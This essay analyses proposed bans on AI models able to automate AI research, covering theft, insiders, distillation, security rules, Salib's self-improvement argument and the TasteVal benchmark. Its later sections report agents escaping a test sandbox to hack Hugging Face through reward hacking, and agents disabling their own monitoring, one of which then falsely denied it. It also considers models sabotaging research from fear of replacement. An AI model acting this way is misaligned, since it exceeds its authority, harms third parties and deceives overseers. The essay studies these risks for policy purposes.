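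RAND recommends guarding the weights by letting very few people reach them, and having those people work through software that runs the model without letting them copy it. This does not stop an insider from misusing the model without copying it. A researcher with access to the model and a large computing budget could set it to work on AI research inside the company and label the project as something else, without having to smuggle anything out or find any chips. The company's best defence is to check what its own computers are doing, which is one of the safeguards Clymer and colleagues recommend.

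### Customers

Customers of an online service never get the weights, so they can misuse the model only through the service. They can ask it for help with AI research, or they can train their own model on its answers, which is called distillation. Distillation is common and often legitimate, but it can also give a customer control of a model that has much of the original's skill without its safeguards.

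A White House memorandum of April 2026 found that foreign entities, mostly based in China, were running "deliberate, industrial-scale campaigns" to distil American frontier models, according to CNAS (2026), a defence think tank. The campaigns that became public in February used fake accounts and evaded the companies' defences, according to the legal journal Just Security, which adds that outsiders can't easily measure how much a campaign gains. IFP cites an industry estimate that stopping distillation could add about seven months to the American lead. That would make distillation a serious leak, though American companies have an interest in a high estimate.

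People can also gain unauthorised access to a model without copying its weights. Fortune (2026) reports that in April a group on the chat service Discord got into Mythos while Anthropic was still restricting it, and that one member had links to an Anthropic supplier. Because the group did not have the weights, Anthropic could cut off the group's access.

That makes customers the easiest of the five to contain. The developer can limit how much each account uses, check who is behind it and close it. A customer who distils the model gets only an imitation, which probably matches the original less well on long research projects than on questions with short answers. None of this helps if the developer does not mind what the customer is doing. For example, a large AI company could pay a friendly competitor for the forbidden research.

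### The developer and its government

A developer that decides to break its own licence already has the weights, chips, data and staff, and it also has a motive. *Why Anthropic Is Sounding the Alarm on the Next Generation of AI* (Goldstein, 2026) quotes Anthropic's explanation that a pause would be hard to police because "the incentive to defect quietly is enormous", since whoever continues while others stop could end up in the lead.

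Hiding the work might not be very hard, depending on how well inspectors can see inside the company. According to IFP, the leading companies now use more computing power to develop their next models than to serve the public. A company could therefore start to automate its research by changing what its research computers do, without taking any computers away from its customers, which outsiders might notice.

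Against this actor, a ban on the model itself has an advantage, because training takes months, during which inspectors could catch a cheat. The advantage is smaller if the company already has a model just below the legal threshold, because some extra training might push it over the threshold at a fraction of the cost of starting again. Goldstein also quotes Anthropic's warning that training runs are far easier to conceal than missile silos.

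A government does not have to break the law, because it can exempt itself or order the company to cooperate. The American government is already closely involved with the strongest models. In June 2026 the Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to cut off all foreign nationals from its two newest models. Goldstein also cites reports that the company had placed half a dozen engineers inside the National Security Agency (NSA) to work on offensive cyber operations. The Next Web (2026) reports that the NSA was allowed to keep using Mythos on classified networks while the administration made Anthropic disable it elsewhere.

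These episodes show that officials can decide who uses a privately owned model, and that they may keep it for themselves when they consider it too dangerous for others. The government did not seize any weights, and no one has reported that it used the model to automate AI research. If a research-capable model existed during a crisis with China, a promise to use it only for medicine would probably be broken.

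A capability-based ban would leave such a government with no existing model to take over. It could still repeal the ban and order companies to build one. That would take months and many people would know about it, so other politicians or countries would have some chance to object.

### How far the replies reach

Opponents of a capability-based ban have four good replies, but all of them are mainly about thieves. The table shows whether the obstacle each reply describes would stop or seriously limit each actor.

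| Reply | Outside thief | Insider | Customer | Developer | Government |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Research needs enormous computing power | Yes for criminals and small states; partly for China | Only one who takes the file elsewhere | Most of them | No | Not a major power |
| Stolen models age quickly | Partly | Partly, if the insider sells the file | Partly, for distilled copies | No | No |
| Rivals may soon have equals | Makes theft less useful to a state with strong AI companies | Only one who sells to such a state | Only a rival AI company | No | No |
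| Security rules could replace a ban | Yes, but least well against the top states | Mostly | Partly, through checks on accounts | No | No |

The reply about computing power is strongest when the thieves are ordinary criminals. RAND argued in 2024 that a thief can easily abuse stolen weights, because running a model cost less than half a cent per thousand tokens (the fragments of words that models process). This is true for someone who wants malicious code. But AI research also requires training new models and running thousands of experiments, and a gang with a few rented computers could do very little of that. The argument from theft is therefore stronger for hacking or biological weapons than for a runaway research loop.

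Even some states would struggle to exploit a stolen model. In *Why Steal Model Weights?*, Banerjee doubts that Russia could make money by selling access to one, because it lacks the chips to compete with OpenAI on price. The same shortage would slow any research Russia tried to do with the model.

China, by contrast, has a great deal of computing power, even though IFP puts the American advantage at roughly ten to one. Chinese companies can also use chips abroad. The White House has said that the Chinese company Moonshot AI trained its Kimi K3 model on advanced Nvidia chips that it accessed through cloud services in Thailand.

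A thief who steals a company's model could overtake the company with a tenth of its computing power if the company obeys an activity-based ban and the thief does not. Suppose that full automation would make an American company's research ten times as fast, but the ban denies it any speed-up. If the speed of research is proportional to computing power, a thief who automates everything goes at the same pace as the company. If speed rises only with the square root of computing power, the thief goes about three times as fast. Both assumptions are crude, and a real thief would also need skilled staff, but a thief's shortage of chips offers much less protection when only the victim obeys the ban.

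The next reply is that a stolen model soon goes out of date. IFP estimates that Chinese models have been about eight months behind American ones, so a thief might gain eight months at most. If five holders each face a 3 per cent yearly risk of theft, the chance that a given generation is stolen in those eight months is only about 10 per cent. But if the law allows companies to keep building new models, each new generation is worth stealing, and the chance that someone steals the latest model from at least one of them over five years is again 53 per cent.

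The reply also depends on other developers continuing to improve their models. If a ban on automated research slows the lawful companies, a stolen model stays valuable for longer. And a thief who uses it to develop a better model no longer has to rely on the ageing one.

If rivals are about to build equally good models themselves, they have less reason to steal one, and a ban in a single country achieves less. IFP expects Chinese organisations to be able to widely deploy a model as capable as Mythos by the end of 2026. That is a strong objection to a ban in America alone, but a much weaker one to a treaty that also covers China, because then the rivals would not have equally good models either.

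The worst case for a licence would be a rival, or the licensed company itself, publishing the weights of a research-capable model, because others could then get the model without stealing it. A pure activity-based ban would allow publication, since publishing a model is not using it to improve AI. Anyone who prefers that kind of ban should therefore want a separate rule against publishing such weights, even though that rule would be based on capability.

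### Security rules instead of a ban

Strict security rules would address theft most directly. In the illustration with five holders, cutting the yearly risk from 3 per cent to 0.3 per cent lowers the five-year chance of a theft from 53 per cent to 7 per cent. Keeping the model at one site instead of five lowers it further, to 1.5 per cent.

The technology for this largely exists. RAND's *Highly Secure Inference Data Centers* (2026) concludes that companies or governments could build Level 5 facilities for running trained models today, using proven methods such as hardware that lets data travel in only one direction. IFP cites RAND estimates of $37 million to $50 million for a small trial version and $277 million to $345 million for a large one, which frontier AI companies could easily afford.

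Such a building has limited connections to the outside, its software is fixed and few people may enter, so RAND recommends it for national security, emergencies and pilot projects rather than general use. A hospital might send scans there and get back short reports, which contain little data. Selling a coding assistant to millions of people from the same building would be much harder. These facilities also protect models after training, but while a company is still training a model, its engineers constantly change the software and need access to the system, and a thief could copy the weights then.

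No American rule requires anything close to this. The US standards agency NIST published a draft on data centre security in July 2026, but *A New Framework for AI Data Center Security* (2026) notes that it is voluntary for private companies. RAND has described several ways to enforce standards. The government could impose them on high-risk developers or require them from companies that want federal customers, or an industry group could certify its own members. Direct regulation suits a research-capable model best, because a company that won't sell to the government could ignore a purchasing requirement, and competitors have reasons to be lenient when certifying each other. Even under a strict law, Level 5 sites may not be ready before the first fully research-capable model, because builders have to plan them years ahead, from the building to the hardware.

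A law could deal with that gap by barring a company from training or keeping a research-capable model until its facilities had passed a security inspection. The rule would work like a capability-based ban until the company passed, and like a mixed ban afterwards. This would address most of the worry about thieves and insiders without permanently outlawing useful models.

Good security would not prevent misuse by the people who control the model. A company can guard its weights perfectly and still use them for forbidden research, and good security would make that research harder for outsiders to detect. IFP also wants the government to build its own secure computing cluster, to which companies could move highly sensitive weights if necessary. That would better protect the weights from foreign spies, but it would also make a takeover by the American government easier.

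## Whether a research-capable model's own goals make it dangerous under any licence

Guards and locks protect the medical model from people, but some supporters of a capability-based ban worry more about the model itself. A licence restrains the company that holds it because the company can lose money and its executives can go to prison. A model faces neither penalty, so if it had aims that its makers did not intend, the licence would give it no reason not to pursue them.

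The argument is that skill at AI research would make a model with its own goals more dangerous, because it could improve itself, build a stronger successor, or shape the models its developer asks it to train so that they share its aims. It might do so whatever its goals were, because greater ability helps with almost any aim. *Won't AIs fix their own flaws as they get smarter?*, an If Anyone Builds It web page that accompanies a book on the dangers of superintelligence, gives the usual conclusion: "If AIs can improve themselves, they probably will."

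Law cannot deter a model at present, but that could change. In the AXRP podcast interview *Peter Salib on AI Rights for Human Safety* (2025), the law professor Peter Salib argues for letting AIs make contracts, hold property and bring legal claims. A model that owned property would have something to lose by breaking the law. None of the proposed bans includes anything like this, and a model that expected to gain far more than it could lose by breaking the rules would still have little reason to follow them.

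### What the argument needs

A model's own goals can lead it to do forbidden research only if it has the ability, a motive and an opportunity. Opportunity means access to the relevant code, data or weights, and enough computing power.

The computing power a model would need to pursue its own goals depends on what it does. Secretly training a successor from scratch would occupy a large part of a data centre for weeks or months, and a company that checks its own computers should notice. Improving the software tools around an existing model takes far less. Shaping a model that the developer has asked it to build takes no extra computing power, because the developer supplies the chips, the data and the permission. This last possibility worries methodical critics of automated research most, with some reason, since the work would look like the model's assigned job.

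| Requirement | Capability-based ban | Activity-based ban | Ban RSI's mixed rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ability | Removes it, if developers obey and the threshold is low enough | Leaves it | Leaves it, but adds safeguards against using it |
| Motive | Leaves it | Leaves it | Leaves it |
| Opportunity | Leaves it for weaker models | Removes the access that comes with research work | Does the same for models above the threshold |
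| Computing power | Leaves it | Removes what a company would assign to automated research | Does the same for models above the threshold |

An activity-based ban therefore reduces this danger more than its critics tend to acknowledge. If nobody may use the medical model for AI research, it is never given the training code or large amounts of computing power, and it has no successor to shape. The remaining risk is that it gains access without permission.

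A capability-based ban removes the ability itself, which is more reliable if it works. But a developer usually has to train a model to find out what it can do, and by then the model is already running on an AI company's computers. A model just below the threshold could also have the same unintended aims, and might be very good at breaking into computers.

### Salib's case that AI will avoid improving itself

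Neither kind of ban removes a model's motive to improve itself, but that motive may be weaker than the argument assumes. In *AI Will Not Want to Self-Improve*, Salib (2024) accepts the usual reasons for people to fear advanced AI and argues that an AI able to improve itself would have the same reasons to fear a more capable successor. He uses words like "fear" to describe how a system that pursues goals would act, without assuming that it feels anything.

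The usual reasons for thinking a very capable system would be dangerous are that it can have any goal, that almost any goal gives it a reason to gather resources and resist shutdown, and that nobody knows how to give it exactly the goals they want. Salib's first claim is that these reasons also apply when an AI builds the system. Suppose an AI that makes paper clips builds a more capable one and gives it a copy of its own objective. If that objective credits each system only for the paper clips it makes itself, the two will compete for the same metal, and the new system will be the stronger competitor.

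The older AI could instead tie both systems to a single shared score, but training on a score does not reliably produce a system that has the score as its goal. Salib cites an experiment in which researchers rewarded an AI for opening chests in a setting where keys were always scarce. In a new setting with twice as many keys as chests, it went on collecting every key, including the useless ones. The paper clip AI might likewise have come to value bending metal, while its successor might find that casting works better and come to value casting. The shared score would go up, but the result would still be a disaster by the older AI's goals. To avoid this, the older AI would have to find its own goals among billions of numbers and write them into another model, which people cannot do either.

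Salib's second claim is that an AI able to improve itself will probably recognise this danger in time. He considers three abilities an AI might acquire: improving itself, seeing the risk in doing so, and aligning an improved system with its present goals. What the AI does depends on the order in which it acquires them.

| Order of arrival | What the AI does | Salib's first estimate of the danger |
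|---|---|---|
| Improvement, risk, alignment | Improves for a while, then stops until it solves alignment | Moderate |
| Improvement, alignment, risk | Improves without stopping | High |
| Risk, improvement, alignment | Waits until it solves alignment | Low |
| Risk, alignment, improvement | Waits until it can do both | Low |
| Alignment, risk, improvement | Improves as soon as it can | High |
| Alignment, improvement, risk | Improves as soon as it can | High |

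Salib expects AIs to solve easier problems first, and thinks that recognising the risk of self-improvement is easiest, achieving it is harder and alignment is hardest. An AI that understands what improvement means already knows most of what it needs to see the danger, whereas improving itself also takes advanced machine learning. Alignment is harder still because few of the ways to build a capable system would also make it aligned. The same order holds for people, since most can follow the plot of a film about a hostile AI, few can advance the field, and nobody has solved alignment. Salib therefore predicts that progress will level off at roughly human ability, at least if the AIs can influence it.

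If the ranking is wrong, he thinks the reason would often be good news. If alignment is easier than improving AI, people will probably solve it soon, because they can already improve AI. If an AI solves alignment without recognising the risk, capable systems might tend to arrive at good values by themselves. He is more worried that an AI could improve AI before recognising the risk, and he rates a world where that was likely as moderately or highly dangerous.

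The third claim is that AIs that want to avoid improvement could make sure other AIs avoid it too. People keep racing because no company or country trusts the others to stop. But AIs might be able to inspect each other's code or predict what an exact copy will do, and at first only a few could improve themselves. Salib adds that they might also stop people from building stronger AI, partly because people usually stop running an old model once they have a better one.

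That addition makes the rest of the paper less reassuring. A model that fears its successors has a motive to sabotage lawful research. If a company used it for alignment work under an exemption, the company would be relying on a researcher that might prefer some of the work to fail.

### Small changes, copies and solved alignment

Salib's argument is most convincing when the AI would have to train a new model, and much less convincing for modest upgrades. He concedes that running the same model on better hardware is relatively low-risk, but replies that the AI might have to build a chip factory, which people could notice, and that a mind running far faster might develop new priorities. However, a model inside a data centre could use existing chips. It could also write itself better tools or keep better notes, which would not change its weights and would be easy to undo.

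Small risks add up. Suppose that each change raises an AI's ability by 5 per cent and has a 1 per cent chance of altering its goals. After ten changes, the AI is 1.6 times as capable, and there is about a 10 per cent chance that its goals have shifted. After a hundred, it is more than 130 times as capable, but that chance has risen to 63 per cent. These numbers are invented, but they suggest that a cautious AI would make some changes and then stop.

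How far it went would also depend on the alternative. Let p be the chance that a successor keeps the AI's goals, s the chance that such a successor achieves them, and q the chance that the AI achieves them without improving. Ignoring everything else, the AI does better by building the successor when:

p × s > q

With p at 10 per cent and s at 50 per cent, the left side is 5 per cent. An AI with a secure future and a 30 per cent chance of success should not take the risk. One that expects its developer to replace it in three months, and estimates its chance of success at 2 per cent, should take it. Salib treats replacement as a reason for AIs to obstruct human research, but it is just as good a reason for them to take the risk he says they will avoid.

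The same comparison weakens his argument where a developer has asked a model to help train the next one. The successor will be built whether or not the model helps, so the model is choosing between a successor it has influenced and one it has not. Even clumsy influence may look better to it than none, so a model with reason to fear its successor may also have reason to shape it.

An exact copy of an AI has the same weights and therefore the same learned goals. Salib argues that an AI may still have reason not to copy itself, because large groups often behave in ways that none of their members intended, and because its goals may refer to itself. For example, an AI that wants to maximise the metal *it* bends gains a competitor when it makes a copy. He expects such goals by default, since training usually rewards a system for what it does itself. This is plausible in theory, but investigators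 found that the agents that attacked Hugging Face in July 2026 behaved quite differently.

An AI that has solved alignment for itself would lack the caution about self-improvement that Salib relies on for protection, as his own table shows. He is right that an easy solution would help people too, but an AI that found one first would have no obvious reason to share it. The solution would also preserve the AI's own goals, which might not be good. A simple goal may be easier to pass on intact than the complicated mix of things people care about. If so, an AI with more alien goals would have less to fear from improving itself. Exempting alignment research from a ban would also put strong models to work on the problem whose solution would remove their reason for caution. The exemption may still be worth having, but it conflicts with any plan that relies on that caution.

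Finally, the argument concerns AIs that decide for themselves whether to improve, but at present people decide. Claude already does much of the work of building its successors because Anthropic tells it to, and METR estimates that Anthropic's models have been improving about twice as fast, which is not a plateau. Salib allows for this, since his prediction depends on the AIs having a say, and he calls narrow systems that people could use to improve AI "a serious danger". His paper is therefore a reason to worry somewhat less about a model that starts improving itself unprompted, but it gives little reason to drop a rule against companies deliberately using AI to improve AI.

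### The breach of Hugging Face

The July incident is the best evidence so far of what capable agents do without authorisation. OpenAI was testing how well its models could find and exploit security flaws, in an environment meant to be cut off from the internet and with some of the usual safeguards off. The agents got out and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. According to OpenAI's technical report, they compromised parts of Hugging Face's live systems between 11 and 13 July. A research model that OpenAI never intended to release carried out most of the attack.

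The agents were trying to pass the test. OpenAI calls their behaviour reward hacking, which means getting the reward for a task without doing the task as intended. The test's 898 tasks included 198 that no model had ever solved, some of which may be impossible. These unsolved tasks made up 22 per cent of the test but 93 per cent of the tasks that the agents discussed with one another. The agents were more likely to join in the longer they had been working.

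Two METR employees and the chief scientist of Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, examined the agents' records separately. In *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) found that about 1,200 agents had communicated and about 700 had joined the attack. They had AI tools sort the stated motives of 100 agents that joined during the busiest hour. An agent could have several:

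| Stated motive | Agents out of 100 |
|---|---|
| Learning about or reaching the program that marked the test | 97 |
| Finding a solution, or records of other attempts | 89 |
| Gaining shared infrastructure or login details | 66 |
| Helping other agents | 21 |

The investigators did not have time to check this sorting carefully. They are more confident that the agents knew they were exceeding their instructions. One agent wrote, "The user only authorizes target server, not HF infra," and many records contain similar remarks. Ethical doubts rarely changed what the agents did, though one agent refused to take part and another vetoed a plan to email a real researcher.

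How the agents treated each other bears on Salib's expectation that copies will be rivals. About 95 per cent of them were instances of the same research model. Many shared discoveries that did nothing for their own task, and some ran experiments that would probably make them fail it, so that others could learn from the result. This behaviour fits his claim about copies much less well than his claim that AIs can cooperate. One possible explanation is that OpenAI trains its models to work in teams, which Wijk and colleagues mention but did not investigate. Helping a copy of the same model also does not show that an agent would welcome a stronger successor.

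### Two agents that weakened their own monitoring

In October OpenAI described two smaller cases that look more alarming in one respect, because the agents interfered with the company's checks on them. According to ABC News' *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own monitoring* (2026), one agent switched off automatic alerts to the security team during a repair. It had treated an earlier instruction not to send messages during a search as covering the alerts too. The other agent, while moving a program to a new system, removed its monitoring so that the result would match a reference version. It then falsely told the user that it had not removed the monitoring.

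Both agents had considered whether to keep the safeguards, and both read routine coding instructions as permission to weaken them. OpenAI suggests that this could be "benign" over-persistence, in which a model pushes on with its task past limits it should have respected, but admits that it has no "satisfying explanation". Over-persistence explains the removal of the monitoring fairly well. It explains the false denial less well, since the program had already been moved. Two cases are too few to show whether the agent was covering up or simply gave a wrong account of its own work, as models often do.

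### Goals or over-persistence

None of these cases involved unauthorised AI research. The agents that attacked Hugging Face did a lot of what the investigators call research and development, but they were researching how to cheat on a test. They did not train a model or try to make themselves more capable in any lasting way. The October agents were doing ordinary programming. The Decoder's *OpenAI reportedly slows research after its own models secretly coordinated hacks* describes similar incidents at other organisations, including hacks of real organisations by three Claude models during tests. Those incidents were also break-ins rather than attempts to improve AI.

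Another long-running model that OpenAI used internally explored other computing resources without a clear reason, according to Webull's *OpenAI Warns Autonomous AI Agents Could Learn To Bypass Safeguards*. This is the nearest thing to a warning sign. A model that wanted to train a successor would need to explore such resources, but so would one looking for a faster way to finish its job. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) attributes the general risk to persistence, which gives long-running models more chances to take unwanted actions.

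Most of the evidence from July also points to the task rather than to the model's own goals. The agents broke out mainly when they could not pass the test honestly, and when OpenAI later ran the test with the instructions and software that ChatGPT uses, the tendency to attack infrastructure could fall more than a hundredfold. Behaviour driven by a settled aim of the model's own should vary less with the setting, although a model hiding such an aim might also behave better when it expected supervision.

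But over-persistence doesn't rule out unintended goals. OpenAI found that its training had sometimes rewarded cheating, and that cheating became more common as training went on. The agents had apparently learned to get tasks marked as passed, which is not quite what their makers wanted, much as the AI in the chest experiment learned to collect keys. Two thirds of the sampled agents also sought infrastructure or login details in general, which are useful for almost anything.

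The incidents are good evidence that models can knowingly act on aims their makers did not intend. They are much weaker evidence that a model can have long-term plans that last beyond its current job, which secretly building a successor would seem to require.

The agents did harm through their skill at hacking, and an equally skilled model with no talent for AI research could have done the same. Sanders and Casar's bill has a separate clause on hacking that would cover such a model. A pure activity-based ban would not cover even OpenAI's model, because OpenAI was testing its hacking skills and had not set it to work on AI. What the agents did is therefore also weak evidence for a ban on research-capable models in particular.

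Over-persistence could nevertheless lead a licensed model into AI research without any secret plan. Suppose a hospital tells the medical model to find tumours in a kind of scan that it reads badly. An obvious solution, if the model knows how, is to train a better image reader. If it did so with the hospital's patient records and a few rented chips, it would break an activity-based ban in order to do a task its licence allows. One better image reader would not cause an intelligence explosion, but the hospital would never have asked for the forbidden research, and the threat of a fine would have prevented it only by leading the hospital to limit the model's access.

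## Testing whether a system can automate AI research

An inspector visiting that hospital could enforce an activity-based ban by looking for rented chips or training code, but a capability-based ban would require her to find out what the medical model could do, including things nobody had ever asked it to do. The phrase "automate or greatly accelerate" in Sanders and Casar's bill gives her little guidance. The leading AI companies have written more detailed thresholds for their own use, so their safety policies are a good place to look for better wording.

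### The companies' own thresholds

The current version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), in effect since July, has one threshold for automated AI research, which the company can reach in two ways. OpenAI and Google DeepMind each have two levels. The OpenAI wording below is from April 2025, and the DeepMind wording is from September 2025, though DeepMind updated that version in April 2026.

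| Threshold | What it takes to cross it | What crossing it triggers |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Models could replace all its research scientists and engineers at no more than five times the cost, or AI progress doubles, plausibly because of automation | Security projects, full logging of AI development, alignment checks and a published risk report with outside review |
| OpenAI, "High" | The model helps each researcher as much as a very good mid-career engineer would, compared with 2024 | Safeguards before release, and security controls during development |
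| OpenAI, "Critical" | A superhuman AI research scientist, or a new generation of model in a fifth of the time it took in 2024, for several months running | Safeguards during development, even if the company never plans to release the model |
| DeepMind, acceleration | The model's use makes AI progress substantially faster than its historical rate | Tighter security for the weights, and a review of the case that the model is safe |
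| DeepMind, automation | The model could do the work of any Google team that improves AI, at about the same total cost | Still tighter security, and the same review |

None of these thresholds prohibits automated research. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) lists OpenAI and DeepMind among the developers that have set conditions for halting development, but those conditions concern missing safeguards, so a company that has the safeguards can continue. Anthropic's commitments are looser. According to GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, the company promises to pursue the relevant goals in its safety roadmap, and the policy describes such goals as public targets rather than hard commitments. Anthropic recommends much stricter measures for the whole industry but says it cannot promise to follow them alone.

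This wording would therefore have to meet a much higher standard in a law than in a company policy. A company can use a vague threshold as a reminder to take more care and revise it when it stops making sense, but a court can do neither.

Anthropic's "double the rate of progress" is the most exact of these definitions. It means making two years' normal progress in one year. In the policy's example, computing power and algorithmic efficiency each triple in a normal year, for a combined ninefold gain (3 × 3). A company that doubled its rate would make two years' gain, which is 81-fold (9 × 9), in one year.

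This standard is more demanding than it sounds. If computing power still grows only threefold in a year, algorithms have to become 81 / 3 = 27 times as efficient for overall progress to double, which means making three normal years of algorithmic progress in one. A law aimed at doubling researchers' productivity would apply to a company much earlier. Anthropic (2026) clarified in April that it did not mean doubled productivity, because readers could take the February wording either way.

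Even the clarified threshold has proved hard to apply. On 9 November 2026 Anthropic published an assessment concluding, with some uncertainty, that Claude Mythos 5.2 did not meet the threshold. The next day the company told investors in a filing that it had met the threshold, based on its overall rate of progress and the models it expected next. Zinner (2026), in *Derived from Lagging Indicators*, points out that both statements can be true, because one is about a single model and the other is about the company's research.

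An outside review, METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), found it plausible that the threshold had been crossed earlier, by the models Anthropic had in July. METR had seen a great deal of the company's internal data, so secrecy alone doesn't explain the disagreement. Expert witnesses in a trial could easily disagree in the same way.

A criminal law also couldn't include the part of the definition that counts expected progress, because a company would then be guilty of possessing a model it had not yet built. The other part, about replacing the whole research staff, does concern what existing models can do, but a prosecutor could hardly test it without taking the staff off their work.

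### One model in two laboratories

A rate of progress belongs to a laboratory as much as to a model. Suppose AI can help with a fraction f of the work and does that part s times faster, while people do the rest at their old speed. The acceleration factor is then:

1 / ((1 − f) + f / s)

If AI does 80 per cent of the work ten times faster, all the work together gets done 1 / (0.2 + 0.08) ≈ 3.6 times faster. In a laboratory where the same model can help with only half of the work, the speedup is 1 / (0.5 + 0.05) ≈ 1.8 times.

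| Share of the work AI can help with | Acceleration if AI is ten times faster | Acceleration if AI takes no time at all |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1.8 | 2 |
| 80% | 3.6 | 5 |
| 95% | 6.9 | 20 |
| 100% | 10 | No limit |

If a law set the limit at a threefold acceleration, only the first laboratory would break it, although both held identical files. The second might accelerate less because its code is messier, its experiments spend most of their time waiting for chips, or its rules require people to approve every step. Its managers could later drop that requirement, and the acceleration would rise without any change to the model that an inspector could find.

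The formula is somewhat too rigid, because laboratories rearrange their work around whatever can be done quickly. If code takes almost no time to write, researchers can try ten ideas instead of thinking hard about which one to try. METR's Thomas Kwa argues that where the other work is a strict bottleneck, even the amount of code produced can rise only up to a limit as coding gets faster, though some of his colleagues disagree with his assumptions. The result depends on the laboratory whether or not the limit is strict.

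The drafters could count only how much the model speeds up its owner's research. The hospital would then comply, and so would someone who bought stolen weights, until the weights were moved to a better laboratory. Or they could count how much the model would speed up research in the best laboratory, but then the hospital's compliance would depend on facts about Anthropic or OpenAI that it can't know. Neither version gives an ordinary owner a rule that is both fair and useful. A more promising approach is to test every model with the same tasks, tools and computing power, and define the limit as a score on that test.

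### TasteVal

*TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) tests one part of AI research, which is designing experiments and drawing the right conclusions from them. Its eight tasks cover work such as choosing pretraining data, fine-tuning models and making them resist hostile prompts. The tasks are secret, but in a published example that is not part of the test, the model has to pick 500 million tokens of training text from about 5 billion tokens of raw web pages in nine languages. The goal is for a small model trained on the selection to predict good text in all nine languages as well as possible.

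The model under test describes each experiment in words, and a second AI agent, always Claude Opus 4.8, writes the code, runs it on a single H100 chip and reports the results. The model then decides what to try next. An attempt ends after 40 hours of chip time or 120 hours in total, whichever comes first. Because the same agent writes the code for every model, a better score should reflect better choices of experiment.

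For comparison, 24 human experts worked under the same limits and with the same AI programmer, and at least two attempted each task. They had recently worked at organisations such as OpenAI, Google DeepMind and the University of Oxford. Jaffe and Sherburn paid them to read about the relevant field for 4 to 16 hours beforehand, and did not let them use AI to design experiments or interpret results. The best human attempt at each task is the standard for that task.

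The main measure is a compute multiplier:

chip time the expert needed to reach a score / chip time the model needed to reach it

If the expert took 20 hours and the model took 10, the multiplier is 2. Jaffe and Sherburn average the multiplier across attempts and tasks. The best of the 20 models they tested, Claude Opus 5.5, scored 2.3. An attempt by Opus 5.5 cost about $282 on average, compared with $9,123 for an expert, most of it salary.

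A number like this is much closer to the inspectors' 8 kilograms of plutonium than anything in the companies' policies is, but it is not yet very precise. The 95 per cent confidence interval for Opus 5.5 runs from 1.15 to 4.37, mainly because the model's advantage varies widely between tasks. If the legal limit were 1, a prosecutor could make a decent case that the model was over it, but if the limit were 2, she probably couldn't. For Claude Fable 5.1, the estimate is 1.68 and the interval runs from 0.76 to 3.81, so this model might be worse than the experts.

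More tasks would narrow these intervals. Each task took about 30 hours to design and build, and the experts' attempts cost thousands of dollars apiece. That is very little compared with the value of a product that a ban would remove, and a regulator could afford hundreds of tasks.

The pace of change is a harder problem, because whether a legislature sees an emergency or steady progress depends on which measure it chooses. The multiplier of the best models has doubled about every three months since December 2025, after doubling every 14 months before that. If this continued for the year or so that a bill might take to pass, the best models would become 16 times as efficient. But the quality of the final result, ignoring how much chip time it took, has doubled only every 14.6 months throughout, with no sign of acceleration. Both trends come from the same experiments.

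### What TasteVal leaves out

The test gives the model a problem, so it does not measure skill at choosing one. That skill is hard to measure numerically. Researchers at Anthropic built a separate test called TASTE, in which the model picks the better proposal from each of 92 pairs of proposals for safety research. Models matched the answer key about 60 per cent of the time, where guessing would give 50. But human researchers match it only about 77 per cent of the time, so a company could reasonably argue in court that some of the key's answers were wrong.

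TasteVal's tasks also have an unusually clear goal. The model gets a reliable score after each experiment, whereas researchers at a frontier company often have to work out what to measure. When Jaffe and Sherburn withheld the score and the scoring rule on four tasks, the multiplier of Claude Opus 5.0 fell from 1.12 to 0.54. With so few tasks, the drop could be due to chance. The experts also had the score, so 0.54 probably understates how well the model would compare with experts working without it. The result still suggests that a model can perform like an expert when the goal is clear but noticeably worse when it has to work out the goal itself.

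The experiments are also much smaller than frontier training. Each runs on one chip, and nobody has to coordinate with colleagues. Frontier training uses many thousands of chips at once, and some problems appear only at that scale.

Jaffe and Sherburn also checked whether models produced new ideas. They had an AI system classify 540 of the models' final submissions by how far each departed from published work, and it found none with an invented component. This offers limited reassurance, because the experts invented nothing either. All of their submissions fell into the categories for tuning, combining or modifying known methods. Forty hours of chip time may be too little for anyone to invent something. People kept one advantage in being more careful about statistics. The strongest of them began by measuring how much results varied by chance and later ignored any improvement smaller than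 that, while Fable 5.1 rarely repeated an experiment to check the result.

So a multiplier above 1 does not show that a model can automate AI research, and a model with a multiplier below 1 could still seriously undermine a ban's purpose. For example, a model that needs twice as much chip time as an expert could still speed up research at a company that has plenty of chips and few experts.

Using the test in court would raise another difficulty, because it works only while the tasks stay secret. Otherwise, developers could train on them, deliberately or by accident. But a company whose executives could go to prison would want to know in advance what the test contains, and a defendant would want to examine it. A regulator could publish a syllabus and old tasks, as examination boards do, provided it kept writing new ones.

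### Why a low score proves little

A high score on a well-designed test is good evidence of ability once the testers have ruled out cheating, but a low score may only mean that they did not try hard enough to draw out the model's best performance. This process, called elicitation, can involve prompting, tools, further training or more computing time, and nobody knows when it is complete.

Jaffe and Sherburn describe their elicitation as limited, and one of their experiments suggests how much capability it might have missed. They made Opus 5.0 keep thinking while an experiment ran, until it had produced 200,000 tokens or the experiment finished. Its efficiency rose by 38 per cent and its cost by 53 per cent, but the uncertainty interval for the efficiency gain included zero. Other changes made no detectable difference. When Opus 4.8 did the programming itself instead of describing experiments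 to a second agent, its multiplier was 0.80 rather than 0.84, which is well within the noise.

Repetition is an even simpler way to get more out of a model. If it solves a problem in one attempt out of ten, the chance that at least one of 30 independent attempts succeeds is:

1 − 0.9^30 ≈ 96%

According to TasteVal's figures, 30 attempts by Opus 5.5 cost slightly less than one by an expert. A tester who sees the model fail once therefore learns little about what a company could do by running it many times, at least where people can recognise a good answer.

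Developers' tests can understate what their own models can do. In 2024 Anthropic disclosed that some of its tests had left out basic techniques, including taking the best of several attempts and letting the model reason step by step. It thought the omissions probably had little effect.

Better tools can also arrive after the test. A hospital might buy a legal model in January and find it illegal by June because somebody had released software that made the same weights much better at research. The obvious remedy is to set the limit low enough to leave a margin. An early version of Anthropic's policy included such a margin, but the company admitted in 2024 that its methods could not predict future gains with much confidence.

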